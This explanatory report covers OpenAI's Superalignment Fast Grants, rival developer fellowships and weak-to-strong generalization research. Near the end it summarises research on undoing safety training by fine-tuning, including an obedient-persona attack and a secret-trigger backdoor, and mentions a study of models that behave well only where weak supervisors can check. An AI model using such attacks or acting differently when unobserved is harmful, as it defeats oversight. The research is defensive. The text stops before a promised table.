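# OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and developer-funded fellowships as recruitment into AI alignment

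## Why do AI developers pay outside researchers to work on alignment?

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants were a $10 million program for research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced the grants on 14 December 2023 together with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits, individual researchers and graduate students could apply, even with no experience in the field. OpenAI dissolved the team behind the grants five months after the announcement, but developers kept paying outside researchers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started a fellowship for them in 2025, and OpenAI started its own in 2026.

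These programs arose from a worry about how developers train their models today, largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read several of a model's answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer a person would like. The developer then trains the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

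This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the announcement of the program, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No reviewer could reliably say whether the code is safe to run. Reviewers would instead rate whether it looks safe, and training would push the model toward code that looks safe. It is unclear how sure OpenAI was that this would happen. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* stated that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than people. By December, OpenAI was saying less strongly that techniques that depend on human supervision "may no longer be sufficient". Neither claim could be tested, because nobody had a superintelligent model.

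### The Superalignment team and its compute

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment, who had spent four years at the AI lab DeepMind working on human feedback and related methods. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined the new one. The team aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027. OpenAI specified in a footnote that a solution had to come with evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety community.

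The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and run it on vast amounts of computing power. To train it, the team would use AI systems to help people judge the outputs of other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. The team would also study how models apply what they learn under supervision to tasks that nobody can supervise. To check the result, it would automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of problems inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. The Fast Grants later offered much of this list to outside researchers as topics, including scalable oversight, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an output) and weak-to-strong generalization (how a strong model behaves after training on labels from a weaker supervisor).

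Superalignment aimed to automate alignment research, but in 2023 people still had to align the first automated researcher before anyone could trust it with the rest of the work. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from soon after the launch, Filan compared the plan to recruiting. Leike agreed and said that recruiting AI scales much better, because a company only has to buy more processors. He hoped to hand over 99% or more of the tasks to AI.

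OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, but didn't specify the yearly amount. One person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never learned whether this meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of it in the last year. The ambiguity turned out to matter little, because the team never received anything close to the pledged share, according to half a dozen of Fortune's sources. They said the team instead drew far less compute from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

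OpenAI also advertised jobs in the announcement of its pledge, telling people who had succeeded in machine learning but had never worked on alignment that this was the time to switch.

### The reasons for looking outside

Few people work on alignment. Leike told Filan that the community trying to make AI more capable was already quite large relative to the alignment community. Three years later, Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, still described safety research as a relatively small field in which companies compete for people with pay and computing resources. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences sees universities as part of the remedy. It says in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* that the leading labs do most of the safety research on the largest models, while academics remain underused. Companies can respond to the shortage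 by hiring, but hiring a professor takes one away from a university, along with any students the professor would have trained there. A grant can get a whole academic lab working on alignment while it stays at the university.

OpenAI also thought that newcomers could be useful quickly. It called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem", and it said in the Fast Grants announcement that the field was young and had plenty of easy gains left. "We're especially excited to bring new people into the field," OpenAI wrote. Leike's account of the work makes this argument only partly convincing. He divided alignment research into ordinary machine learning engineering, such as implementing an experiment, running it and looking at the results, and deciding which experiments would actually improve scalable oversight or interpretability. He thought there was a lot of the second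 kind of work, because the problem was still "so vague and confusing" and the experts disagreed about what to do next. A good machine learning researcher can already do the engineering but needs longer to learn which experiments are worth trying. Until then, an adviser or mentor has to supply that judgment, or the newcomer has to guess.

When Anthropic announced its fellowship in 2024, it wrote that many talented researchers and engineers were interested in AI safety but were "unsure how to pivot into the field". It wanted a broader pool of researchers and aimed the program mainly at mid-career technical professionals. As evidence that the approach worked, it cited about a dozen projects that its staff had completed with outside collaborators over the previous year, many of which had appeared at top venues. That record is respectable but selective, because people who had already found a co-author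 at Anthropic were probably not the ones most unsure how to enter the field.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes a different argument. It announced a $7.5 million contribution to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI reasoned that the big labs are well placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research, and that the field also needs ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. The fund accordingly pays for work in fields as varied as cryptography, economic theory and cognitive science. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) makes a similar case for research on large numbers of interacting AI agents, arguing that no single lab can solve the problem. If a sponsor pays outsiders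 because they think differently, it has to let them choose questions that its own staff would not have chosen. The argument therefore gives little support to a program in which outsiders carry out the sponsor's projects.

Fellowships also help developers hire. A fellowship works as a job trial lasting several months. The sponsor's researchers see how a candidate handles failed experiments and muddled results, which no interview can show them, and the candidate learns what the work is like. Anthropic reported in 2026 that over 35% of the fellows from its past cohorts had joined the company full time. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, promoted the program to readers of a jobs site as a "shot at an AI career". The hiring figure does not establish what Anthropic intended, since a fellowship meant only to enlarge the field would also send some fellows to one of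 the field's main employers. A critic could still fairly ask whether such a program serves the field or the sponsor's staffing.

Publicity may be part of the reason too. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced its new fellowship on social media hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing is weak evidence of motive, because a five-month program with mentors and a workspace takes more than a few hours to arrange, although a company usually knows about a magazine's investigation well before publication.

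### Grants, fellowships, credits and posts

Developers have four main ways to pay for alignment research. They differ in who chooses the question, who supervises the work and who employs the researcher.

With a **grant**, researchers propose their own question, usually within the sponsor's list of topics. They stay with their existing employer, typically a university or a nonprofit, and answer to it day to day. The Fast Grants worked this way, including the Superalignment Fellowship for graduate students, which despite its name was a one-year grant of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs.

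An **external fellowship** involves the sponsor much more closely in the work than a grant does. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. The fellows work full time but are not Anthropic employees. OpenAI (2026) likewise offers a monthly stipend and mentors from its own staff, and expects fellows to produce a substantial output such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. This helps people new to the field, who may not know which experiments are worth running, because the mentor already has a view. In return, they give up some of the freedom a grant would have left them. Fellows also don't necessarily get to see inside the company. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces, according to the terms the University of Chicago lists for its students, and OpenAI rules out access to its internal systems.

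**API credits** pay only for the use of a developer's models through its public interface, the API. Researchers choose the question and keep their supervisor and employer. In the fall of 2023, Microsoft's *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023) invited academics to propose projects using leading models on its Azure cloud service; Boston University's *Call for Proposals* capped credits at $20,000 per project. Credits interfere least with the research, but they only help with questions researchers can study from outside the model.

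In an **in-house post**, the developer sets the priorities, supervises the work and pays the salary. The researcher may also get internal access, meaning use of unreleased models, model weights or internal systems. Members of the Superalignment team held such posts.

### What the larger companies offer

Google, Microsoft and Meta also support outside researchers, mostly in AI or computer science generally. Google runs a PhD fellowship that covers eleven fields, from quantum computing to health, and AI safety is one topic within one of them. Universities nominate the students and receive the money. Google states that the award does not increase a student's chances of a job there, so the fellowship is far from a job trial. Google contributes more directly to safety research through Google DeepMind's joint funding call on interacting agents, with Schmidt Sciences and other partners. Cooperative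 AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* sets two grant sizes, up to $300,000 and up to $1 million.

Microsoft's research fellowship gives universities one-time gifts with no restrictions on the money. Applicants have less freedom in choosing a question, because they respond to particular research challenges and the Microsoft researchers attached to those challenges review the proposals. The latest call opened in November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's earlier credits program has ended. *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* had listed aligning AI with human goals, values and preferences as one of its three aims, along with improving human interaction with AI and speeding up scientific discovery.

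Under the current terms of Meta's AI Mentorship Program, PhD students work at a Meta office near their university, part time during the academic year and full time in the summer (Meta, *Visiting Researcher, AI Mentorship Program (PhD)*). The placement lasts a year and can be extended for a second, depending on performance. The University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School, joined in May 2022 (Allen School, 2022). Day to day, the placement is more like an in-house job than a grant, and it covers AI research in general.

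The table lists the main programs by date. The Alignment Project is marked as a pooled fund, meaning that several contributors pay in and a body other than the developers runs it. In February 2026, the UK government announced the fund's first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries, and on the same day named OpenAI and Microsoft as new backers.

| Date | Developer | Program | Instrument | What it offers |
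|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Superalignment team | In-house posts | Research jobs; pledge of 20% of secured compute |
| Fall 2023 | Microsoft | Accelerate Foundation Models Research | Credits | Up to $20,000 per project; program now over |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | Superalignment Fast Grants | Grants | $10 million in total |
| Early 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic Fellows Program | External fellowship | Stipend, compute and mentors; more than 200 fellows by 2026 |
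| November 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft Research Fellowship, 2026 call | Gifts to universities | $17,000 to $47,000, depending on region |
| November 2025 | Meta | AI Mentorship Program, 2026–27 cohort | Placement at Meta | One year of research for PhD students |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Microsoft and others | The Alignment Project | Pooled fund | More than £27 million, about £5.6 million of it from OpenAI |
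| April 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | External fellowship | Stipend, mentors and API credits, September 2026 to February 2027 |
| June 2026 | Google DeepMind, with partners | Call on multi-agent safety | Grants | Up to $10 million in total |
| 2026 cycle | Google | Google PhD Fellowship | Grants through universities | Up to $85,000 a year in the United States and Canada |

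## How did the Superalignment Fast Grants choose people, and what did they provide?

OpenAI took applications for the Fast Grants until 18 February 2024, a little over nine weeks after the announcement. Labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could ask for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for the $150,000 Superalignment Fellowship, half of it a stipend. OpenAI promised to answer applicants within four weeks of the deadline, or by 17 March.

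OpenAI hoped to continue the fellowship after the first year if it went well. A student who needed more compute than the fellowship covered could apply for an ordinary grant instead. People could join several applications for different projects if they listed the others on the form. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue* described further grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on AI agents as part of the same program. OpenAI's announcement does not include them, and nearly all would have fallen below its $100,000 minimum.

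### Where the $10 million came from

OpenAI did not say how much of the money came from Eric Schmidt. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment team member who wrote that he was excited to have made the program happen, thanked Schmidt "for the support" but also gave no figure.

A commenter on Yadav's post about the grants on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety, wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organizations. The commenter, who cited no source, added that OpenAI handled the publicity and administration. TechCrunch reported that Schmidt was supplying "a portion" of the funding, according to the summary in Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming*, so the commenter's claim about the money is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, OpenAI paid no more than $5 million.

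OpenAI had also planned to give prizes. In his talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), given to researchers in the days before the launch, Collin Burns of the Superalignment team promised over $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the team's first paper, along with $7 million in grants. According to a note on the transcript, OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants. Together, the two sums come close to the $10 million that OpenAI announced.

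This change probably helped people who had no funding, because a grant pays before the work is done. Prize entrants have to cover their own time and compute, and most never get the money back. But a prize jury can judge a finished result without considering who produced it, while grant reviewers have only a plan, so they have more reason to look at the applicant's record.

### From application to payment

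OpenAI wanted short applications. It advised applicants to describe their background, exactly what they planned to work on, and why it mattered for aligning AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people). They could link to or attach anything longer. OpenAI also asked for a budget showing how many years the money would cover and how much applicants needed each year, and it asked when they expected to reach their milestones. University applicants also had to check that their institution would accept OpenAI's limit on overhead.

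After reviewing the applications, OpenAI would tell its prospective winners that they had preliminary approval. It would then ask them to confirm some details, run its final checks and formally approve the grant. Winners would also sign a grant agreement. OpenAI posted a template to show applicants roughly what to expect, but it was willing to negotiate the terms and expected to do so with universities in particular. Universities would generally receive the money as a "gift". A gift usually comes with fewer conditions than a research contract, which may commit the university to specific deliverables.

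OpenAI aimed to finish all this and transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval. For some multi-year grants, it planned to pay one year at a time, after a light review of progress.

On this schedule, someone who applied on the last day could have had the money by mid-April 2024, about two months later. It is unclear how often OpenAI met it. Oxford's engineering science department announced its grant only in November, in *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (University of Oxford, 2024), but universities often publicize a grant long after they receive it.

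### The COVID-19 Fast Grants

The name came from an earlier program. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, set up the original Fast Grants in April 2020 with the economist Tyler Cowen and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu, to get money quickly to scientists working on COVID-19. XAGI Labs' *12/14/2023* (2023), an AI news digest from the day OpenAI launched its program, described the new grants as inspired by Collison's. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the connection, but the shared name makes the connection hard to doubt. Schmidt was also linked to the earlier program, as Marginal Revolution's *In Praise of Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison* (2021) lists Schmidt Futures among the original program's donors.

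Cowen announced the original terms in Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants against Covid-19, an extension of Emergent Ventures* (2020). The table sets them beside OpenAI's.

| | COVID-19 Fast Grants | Superalignment Fast Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | April 2020 | December 2023 |
| Money at launch | More than $10 million | $10 million |
| Size of a grant | $10,000 to $500,000 | $100,000 to $2 million |
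| Decision | Under 48 hours | Within four weeks of the deadline |
| Payment | As soon as the university could receive it | Target of one month after preliminary approval |
| Who could apply | Academic scientists already working on COVID-19 | Labs, nonprofits, individuals and graduate students, with or without alignment experience |

OpenAI's four-week decision time was fast compared with ordinary science funding, where a decision can take most of a year, but slow compared with the 48 hours of the original Fast Grants. Cowen and his colleagues had also designed an application that took 30 minutes or less, according to Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*, although they gave reviewers more time in a later round.

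Some of the difference comes from whom each program was meant to fund. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* described the aim of the COVID-19 grants as keeping biomedical researchers' work going at full speed. Reviewers for those grants could judge whether more money would help a scientist's existing project. OpenAI was inviting people who had never worked on alignment, so its reviewers often had to judge whether applicants could do a kind of research they had not yet tried.

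Quick review may also favor people who already have impressive credentials. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, summarized press criticism that the COVID-19 program had prioritized applicants with prominent backgrounds and affiliations. This account deserves some caution because it is secondhand and the site often criticizes philanthropies. But this bias is plausible, because a reviewer with a few minutes for each application can recognize a famous university more easily than they can judge a research plan.

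People on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how much OpenAI should ask applicants. A blogger wanted the application to include extra questions to make applicants think harder about matters the blogger believed they were neglecting. One reader objected that this would make a fast program resemble the process at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The reader thought a form should collect only what the funder needs to find the best applicants quickly, and that the blogger was badly underestimating the burden of asking for more.

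The number of applications supports the objection. OpenAI received 2,700 proposals and funded 50 of them. Adding an hour of work to the form would have taken 2,700 hours of applicants' time, or 54 hours for every grant awarded, nearly all of it from people who got nothing. The blogger's questions might still have been useful in a second round, when far fewer people would have had to answer them. The Alignment Project, the pooled fund that OpenAI later joined, used two rounds. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications and asked only 101 of the applicants for full proposals.

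### What winners received besides money

OpenAI planned to invite winners to a Slack group with its own researchers and alignment researchers from elsewhere, where it hoped members would exchange ideas and early results. It also planned office hours and other chances for winners to discuss research with its staff.

This was much less help than a mentor gives, because no one at OpenAI had agreed to follow a project week to week. A student whose adviser also lacked experience in alignment would have had to find that guidance elsewhere.

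OpenAI asked little of grantees in return. They were to send a brief progress email every quarter and a write-up at the end, which would usually be their papers. OpenAI also expected them to publish their results or otherwise make them public.

OpenAI did not offer grantees any use of its models beyond the public API in its announcement, fine print or answers to applicants' questions, and no known source shows that any winner received such access. It also did not mention free API credits, though grantees could presumably spend some of their grant money on the API. Funders tend to advertise such access when they can provide it. For example, Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy, lists API access from OpenAI and computing support from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety among the benefits of a later AI safety program.

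The lack of access mattered most for interpretability researchers, who need a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A public API does not provide these, so grantees had to study models whose weights anyone could download and hope their findings would carry over to the larger models whose weights OpenAI did not release.

Weak-to-strong generalization was easier to study from outside OpenAI. Burns told his audience that the work took little compute or setup and was "very accessible to academics outside of industry", and he promised to release the team's code. Outside researchers could train a small open model and use its labels to train a larger one, but they could not fully repeat the team's experiments, which used GPT-4 as the strong model.

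### Overhead and the students' compute money

OpenAI capped the indirect cost rate at 10% for colleges and universities. Indirect costs are expenses such as buildings, libraries and administration, and universities take a share of most research grants to cover them. The rate is usually a percentage of the direct costs, which are what the researchers spend on the project itself.

Since the grant has to cover both kinds of cost, the money left for research is:

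direct money = grant / (1 + rate)

At 10% overhead, a $200,000 grant leaves $200,000 / 1.10, or about $182,000, for the research, and the university gets about $18,000. At an illustrative rate of 60%, it leaves $200,000 / 1.60, or $125,000, and the university gets $75,000. The cap would therefore leave the project about $57,000 more, roughly three-quarters of a Superalignment Fellow's stipend. In practice the difference would often be smaller, because universities tend not to charge overhead on some spending, such as large equipment.

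A university that accepts the cap has to cover the rest of its building and administration costs from other sources, and some may prefer to decline. OpenAI therefore told applicants to confirm the rate with their institution before applying.

For the Superalignment Fellowship, OpenAI generally hoped to pay the compute money directly to the student instead of through the university, because it wanted graduate students to decide how to use the compute, "rather than other intermediaries". In many labs, the professor holds the grants and decides which projects get compute, and may prefer to spend it on something other than alignment. With $75,000 of their own, students could run experiments without competing for the lab's budget, though they would still need their adviser's support to turn the work into a dissertation.

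Paying students directly also avoids overhead. If the same $75,000 went through a university, about $68,000 would be left for compute at the capped overhead rate and about $47,000 at a 60% rate.

### The odds of winning

OpenAI funded 50 of the 2,700 proposals, or about 1.9%. Oxford's engineers likewise reported an acceptance rate "below 2%". Funding every proposal at the $100,000 minimum would have cost $270 million. If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million, the average award was $200,000, near the bottom of the advertised range of $100,000 to $2 million. With 50 awards of at least $100,000 each, OpenAI could have made no more than two at the maximum.

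Other funders in the field accepted a larger share of applications. The Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 proposals, or less than 7.5%. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports a lot of AI safety work, accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3%, between May 2023 and March 2024 (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). It rejected 153 without a full evaluation. If a similar share of OpenAI's proposals were plainly unsuitable, the serious ones still had only about a 2.3% chance of being funded.

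OpenAI did not require applicants to have experience in alignment, but the acceptance rate for newcomers could have been well below the overall 1.9%. It is unknown how proposals and awards were split between newcomers and others. If, for illustration, newcomers submitted half of the proposals and won 10 of the 50 awards, their acceptance rate would have been about 0.7%, compared with 3% for everyone else.

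The workload gave reviewers a reason to rely on applicants' track records. Reading 2,700 applications for 20 minutes each would take six people almost four weeks of full-time work, or 900 hours in total, even with only one reader per application. OpenAI had also asked applicants to describe their background. A professor with well-known papers in another part of machine learning could look like a safe choice even with no work on alignment. Someone new to research altogether had much less to show, and the short form left little space to make up for it with a detailed plan.

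Students could get around this by applying with someone established. Oxford's winning proposal was built around a doctoral student's research agenda, but its principal investigator held a research chair in computer vision. The student got to pursue his own ideas, and the professor's record could give reviewers some confidence. This single case doesn't show how often OpenAI funded people without such backing.

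OpenAI's open call let newcomers apply, but it also meant rejecting 2,650 applicants. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, describes a stricter approach in *Grantmaking*. It had limited capacity to evaluate applications, so it considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. Nomination saves hundreds of people from writing proposals that will fail, but it excludes anyone the experts don't already know.

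Applying could still make sense for a newcomer, because the application was short. Dividing $10 million among 2,700 proposals gives an average of about $3,700 each. For an average applicant who spent one working day on the form, the expected return was over $460 an hour, and for one with a quarter of the average chance it was about $115. Two weeks of preparation would reduce the average applicant's return to about $46 an hour. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out more per application, about $6,500, even though its average grant was only about $38,000. That fund was probably the better place to apply for someone who needed a few months' money to try alignment research for the first time.

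## What research did the Fast Grants produce?

OpenAI published the Superalignment team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, on the day it launched the Fast Grants. Its post about the paper presented the grants as a way to "kickstart more research in this area". OpenAI also released the code that Burns had promised. Its guidance for grant applicants put weak-to-strong generalization first.

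To study how people could train a model much more capable than themselves, the team used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the superhuman one. Each experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers. It then labeled a new set of examples and got some of them wrong.
2. They trained the large model, the strong student, on those labels, mistakes included.
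3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Its score is the strong ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling the student had closed:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling model gets 90% and the student gets 75%. The student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50% of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover 0%, and one that matched the ceiling model would recover 100%. The measure is less stable when the supervisor and ceiling model have similar scores. If they scored 88% and 90%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy would move the result by 50 points.

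Training rewards a student for reproducing its supervisor's labels, so it is not obvious why the student should ever outperform the supervisor. The team's explanation was that a large model has already learned a great deal from text, so the labels only have to direct it to the right task, which may be easier for it to learn than the supervisor's particular mistakes.

### What the team found

The team used models from the same family as GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Student models beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the margin varied widely.

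The best results came from 22 language tasks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The paper gives two different baselines for these tasks. According to its introduction, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. The results section gives a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. A change to the training raised recovery to nearly 80%.

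This change, the confidence loss, rewards the student for keeping its own answer when it disagrees with the label. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that later tested the method, describes its simplest form as an average of the supervisor's label and the student's own true-or-false answer. Suppose the supervisor's label gives a statement a 70% chance of being true, but the student's answer is "false", which counts as 0%. Ordinary training would pull the student toward 70%. With equal weights, the new target is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 0%, or 35%, so the student moves toward "false" instead. If the student is confidently wrong, the method may make it more so. In OpenAI's experiments, the method slightly hurt the smaller students and helped most when the student was far larger than its supervisor.

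Chess puzzles, in which the models had to find the best first move, were harder. Students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the performance gap, but recovery could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. The team therefore tried bootstrapping, in which a small model trained a somewhat larger one and so on, through two intermediate sizes. This helped in chess, but only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

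Reward modeling is the task closest to how developers align their models, because the reward model stands in for human judgment during training. On this task, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, added about 10 to 20 points. The team reached 30% to 40% by also stopping training at the best moment, but it found that moment by checking against the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have.

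*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* acknowledges two ways in which the experiment may be easier than the real problem. One is that nobody had trained the student models to predict what small models say, so the finding that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors may not hold for superhuman models. Developers do train models on enormous amounts of human writing, so a superhuman model could be very good at predicting what its human supervisors would say, including their errors.

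The other concerns the students' training text, which probably contained questions much like the test questions, along with good human answers. There might be no such examples of a superhuman model's most important abilities, which could make those abilities harder to draw out. In one small check, the team used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise image models that had been trained without classification labels. The students still did much better than AlexNet. This is useful evidence that the effect does not depend entirely on having answers in the training data, though classifying images is very different from judging a million lines of code.

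The researchers also checked their results against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, which can make a method look better than it is. To guard against this, they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. No method worked in every setting, and they described their methods as proofs of concept that nobody should deploy yet.

### What others made of the experiment

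EleutherAI repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download, using one with 500 million parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. It tried 25 datasets and set aside four on which every model was nearly perfect. On the other 21, the larger model always beat its supervisor. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's private models.

Improving on it proved much harder. EleutherAI retrained students on their own corrected labels, changed the training objective in several ways, and used simple classifiers to clean up the supervisor's mistakes. None of this helped consistently. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but EleutherAI's statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which it considered weak evidence. This is consistent with OpenAI's own results, which show little benefit at these model sizes. Researchers with modest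 computing budgets may therefore be unable to study the method at the larger sizes where it is supposed to work best.

EleutherAI also raised a more basic difficulty. Whether the student generalizes well varies by task, so someone has to check, and checking requires a signal more reliable than the human supervision in doubt.

Theorists tried to work out when the effect should occur. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) shows that the student's gain in accuracy roughly equals its misfit, meaning how far it still disagrees with the supervisor after training on the supervisor's labels. This result is attractive because researchers can measure misfit without knowing the correct answers. But a student can also disagree because it is wrong, so the result depends on assumptions about what the strong model has already learned.

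*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) argues that the effect depends on the "overlap density" of the training data. This is the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern the weak model can use and a hard pattern only the strong model can use. The weak model labels these examples correctly because of the easy pattern. The strong model can then learn to connect the labels with the hard pattern, and use that pattern on examples where the easy one is missing. If this is right, choosing better examples could help as much as a better training method.

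Other results were less encouraging. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports that a weak model's accuracy limits that of a student trained directly on its labels, because the student also learns its mistakes. OpenAI's students had copied some mistakes too, but they usually outperformed their weak supervisors. The difference may lie in the tasks, since OpenAI's language tasks were yes-or-no classifications, while those in the 2024 paper included adopting a persona and solving math problems. That paper proposes having the strong model refine the weak labels before training on them, but *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) concludes that refinement also leaves a substantial gap between what current techniques achieve and what should be possible.

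*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) examines the risk that a strong model will behave well on matters its weak supervisor understands and badly on matters the supervisor does not. A good average score could hide this problem, and the supervisor would see only the good behavior.

Researchers still use the experiment. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps the same three steps and the same formula, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines the role of a model's initial training. But there is little evidence that the Fast Grants led to this work. *Super(ficial)-alignment* acknowledges funding from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and a Beijing government program. That paper and two of the others appeared in May and June 2024, within about three months of OpenAI's deadline for choosing winners, so the research probably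 began before any grant could have paid for it. OpenAI's striking paper and free code may have been enough to attract these researchers.

### Who received the money?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of its 50 winners. It presumably knows from their progress reports what most of them did, but everyone else has to trace them through university announcements, personal websites and the acknowledgements in papers.

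This method is more likely to find winners who published or whose universities advertise grants. A winner whose project failed may have left no public trace. The method can also miss papers whose acknowledgements mention only "OpenAI", since the company has supported academics in other ways, and papers written after a student had moved elsewhere and stopped listing the grant.

The clearest case is Yu Meng's project on learning from imperfect supervision. The University of Virginia announced that Meng, a computer scientist, had received a $200,000 grant for the work. His team planned to compare training data made by people with data made by AI, and to study how training should change as human knowledge changes.

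The University of Oxford named the recipients of its grant but not the amount. Philip Torr led the project with Christian Schroeder de Witt, and the grant was to fund the doctoral research of Constantin Venhoff, who works on interpretability. Two more awards appear in the acknowledgements of papers. Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda, who worked at Princeton on weaknesses in safety training, shared one. The other went to a researcher identified only by the initials RS, who also had support from Stanford Data Science.

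Chien-Ju Ho is probably a fifth recipient. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models*, he received $133,000 to study when weak human supervision can improve a strong model. The project starts from an analogy with chess, where a lower-rated player may learn more from someone slightly better than from a world champion, whose games reach positions the weaker player will seldom see. The topic and amount fit the Fast Grants, but the university does not name the program.

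| Recipient | Institution | Amount | Topic | Earlier work on alignment or safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu Meng | University of Virginia | $200,000 | Learning from imperfect supervision | Unclear |
| Philip Torr, Christian Schroeder de Witt and Constantin Venhoff | University of Oxford | Not public | Interpretability | Torr's group already had safety projects |
| Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda | Princeton University | Not public | Weaknesses in safety training | Yes, including a joint 2023 paper on jailbreaks |
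| "RS" | Stanford, judging by the other funding | Not public | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chien-Ju Ho (probable) | Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 | Weak human supervision | Unclear |

The four confirmed awards are only 8% of the 50, so they don't support conclusions about the other 46, including how many went to newcomers. None of the four is clearly a project on scalable oversight, although OpenAI listed it among its main topics. With so few awards identified, that may well reflect only which grantees left a record.

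### Safety training that reaches only a few words

The most detailed results clearly linked to the grants come from Qi, Panda and their colleagues. Their paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), argues that safety training often takes a shortcut by changing little more than the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's answer. This can be enough because a model writes one token at a time, so the rest of the answer follows from its opening words, which is usually where it refuses a dangerous request. If someone gets the model to begin its answer without refusing, there may be little left to stop it from complying.

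This helps explain why fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can undo a model's safety training so easily. The researchers tried to prevent this by protecting the opening tokens of an answer. Their method starts by updating the model as ordinary fine-tuning does, but the updates at a given position shrink as the model's probabilities there move away from the original model's. They set the constraint at 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and only 0.1 after that, so the model stayed close to its original behavior at the beginning of an answer and could change freely later.

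They tested the method on two open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, against three attacks. In one, they fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. In another, they trained it to take on the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. In the last, they trained it to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret trigger. They also fine-tuned the models on three harmless tasks, since ordinary customers can weaken a model's safety training by accident. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the share was below 2% for both models.

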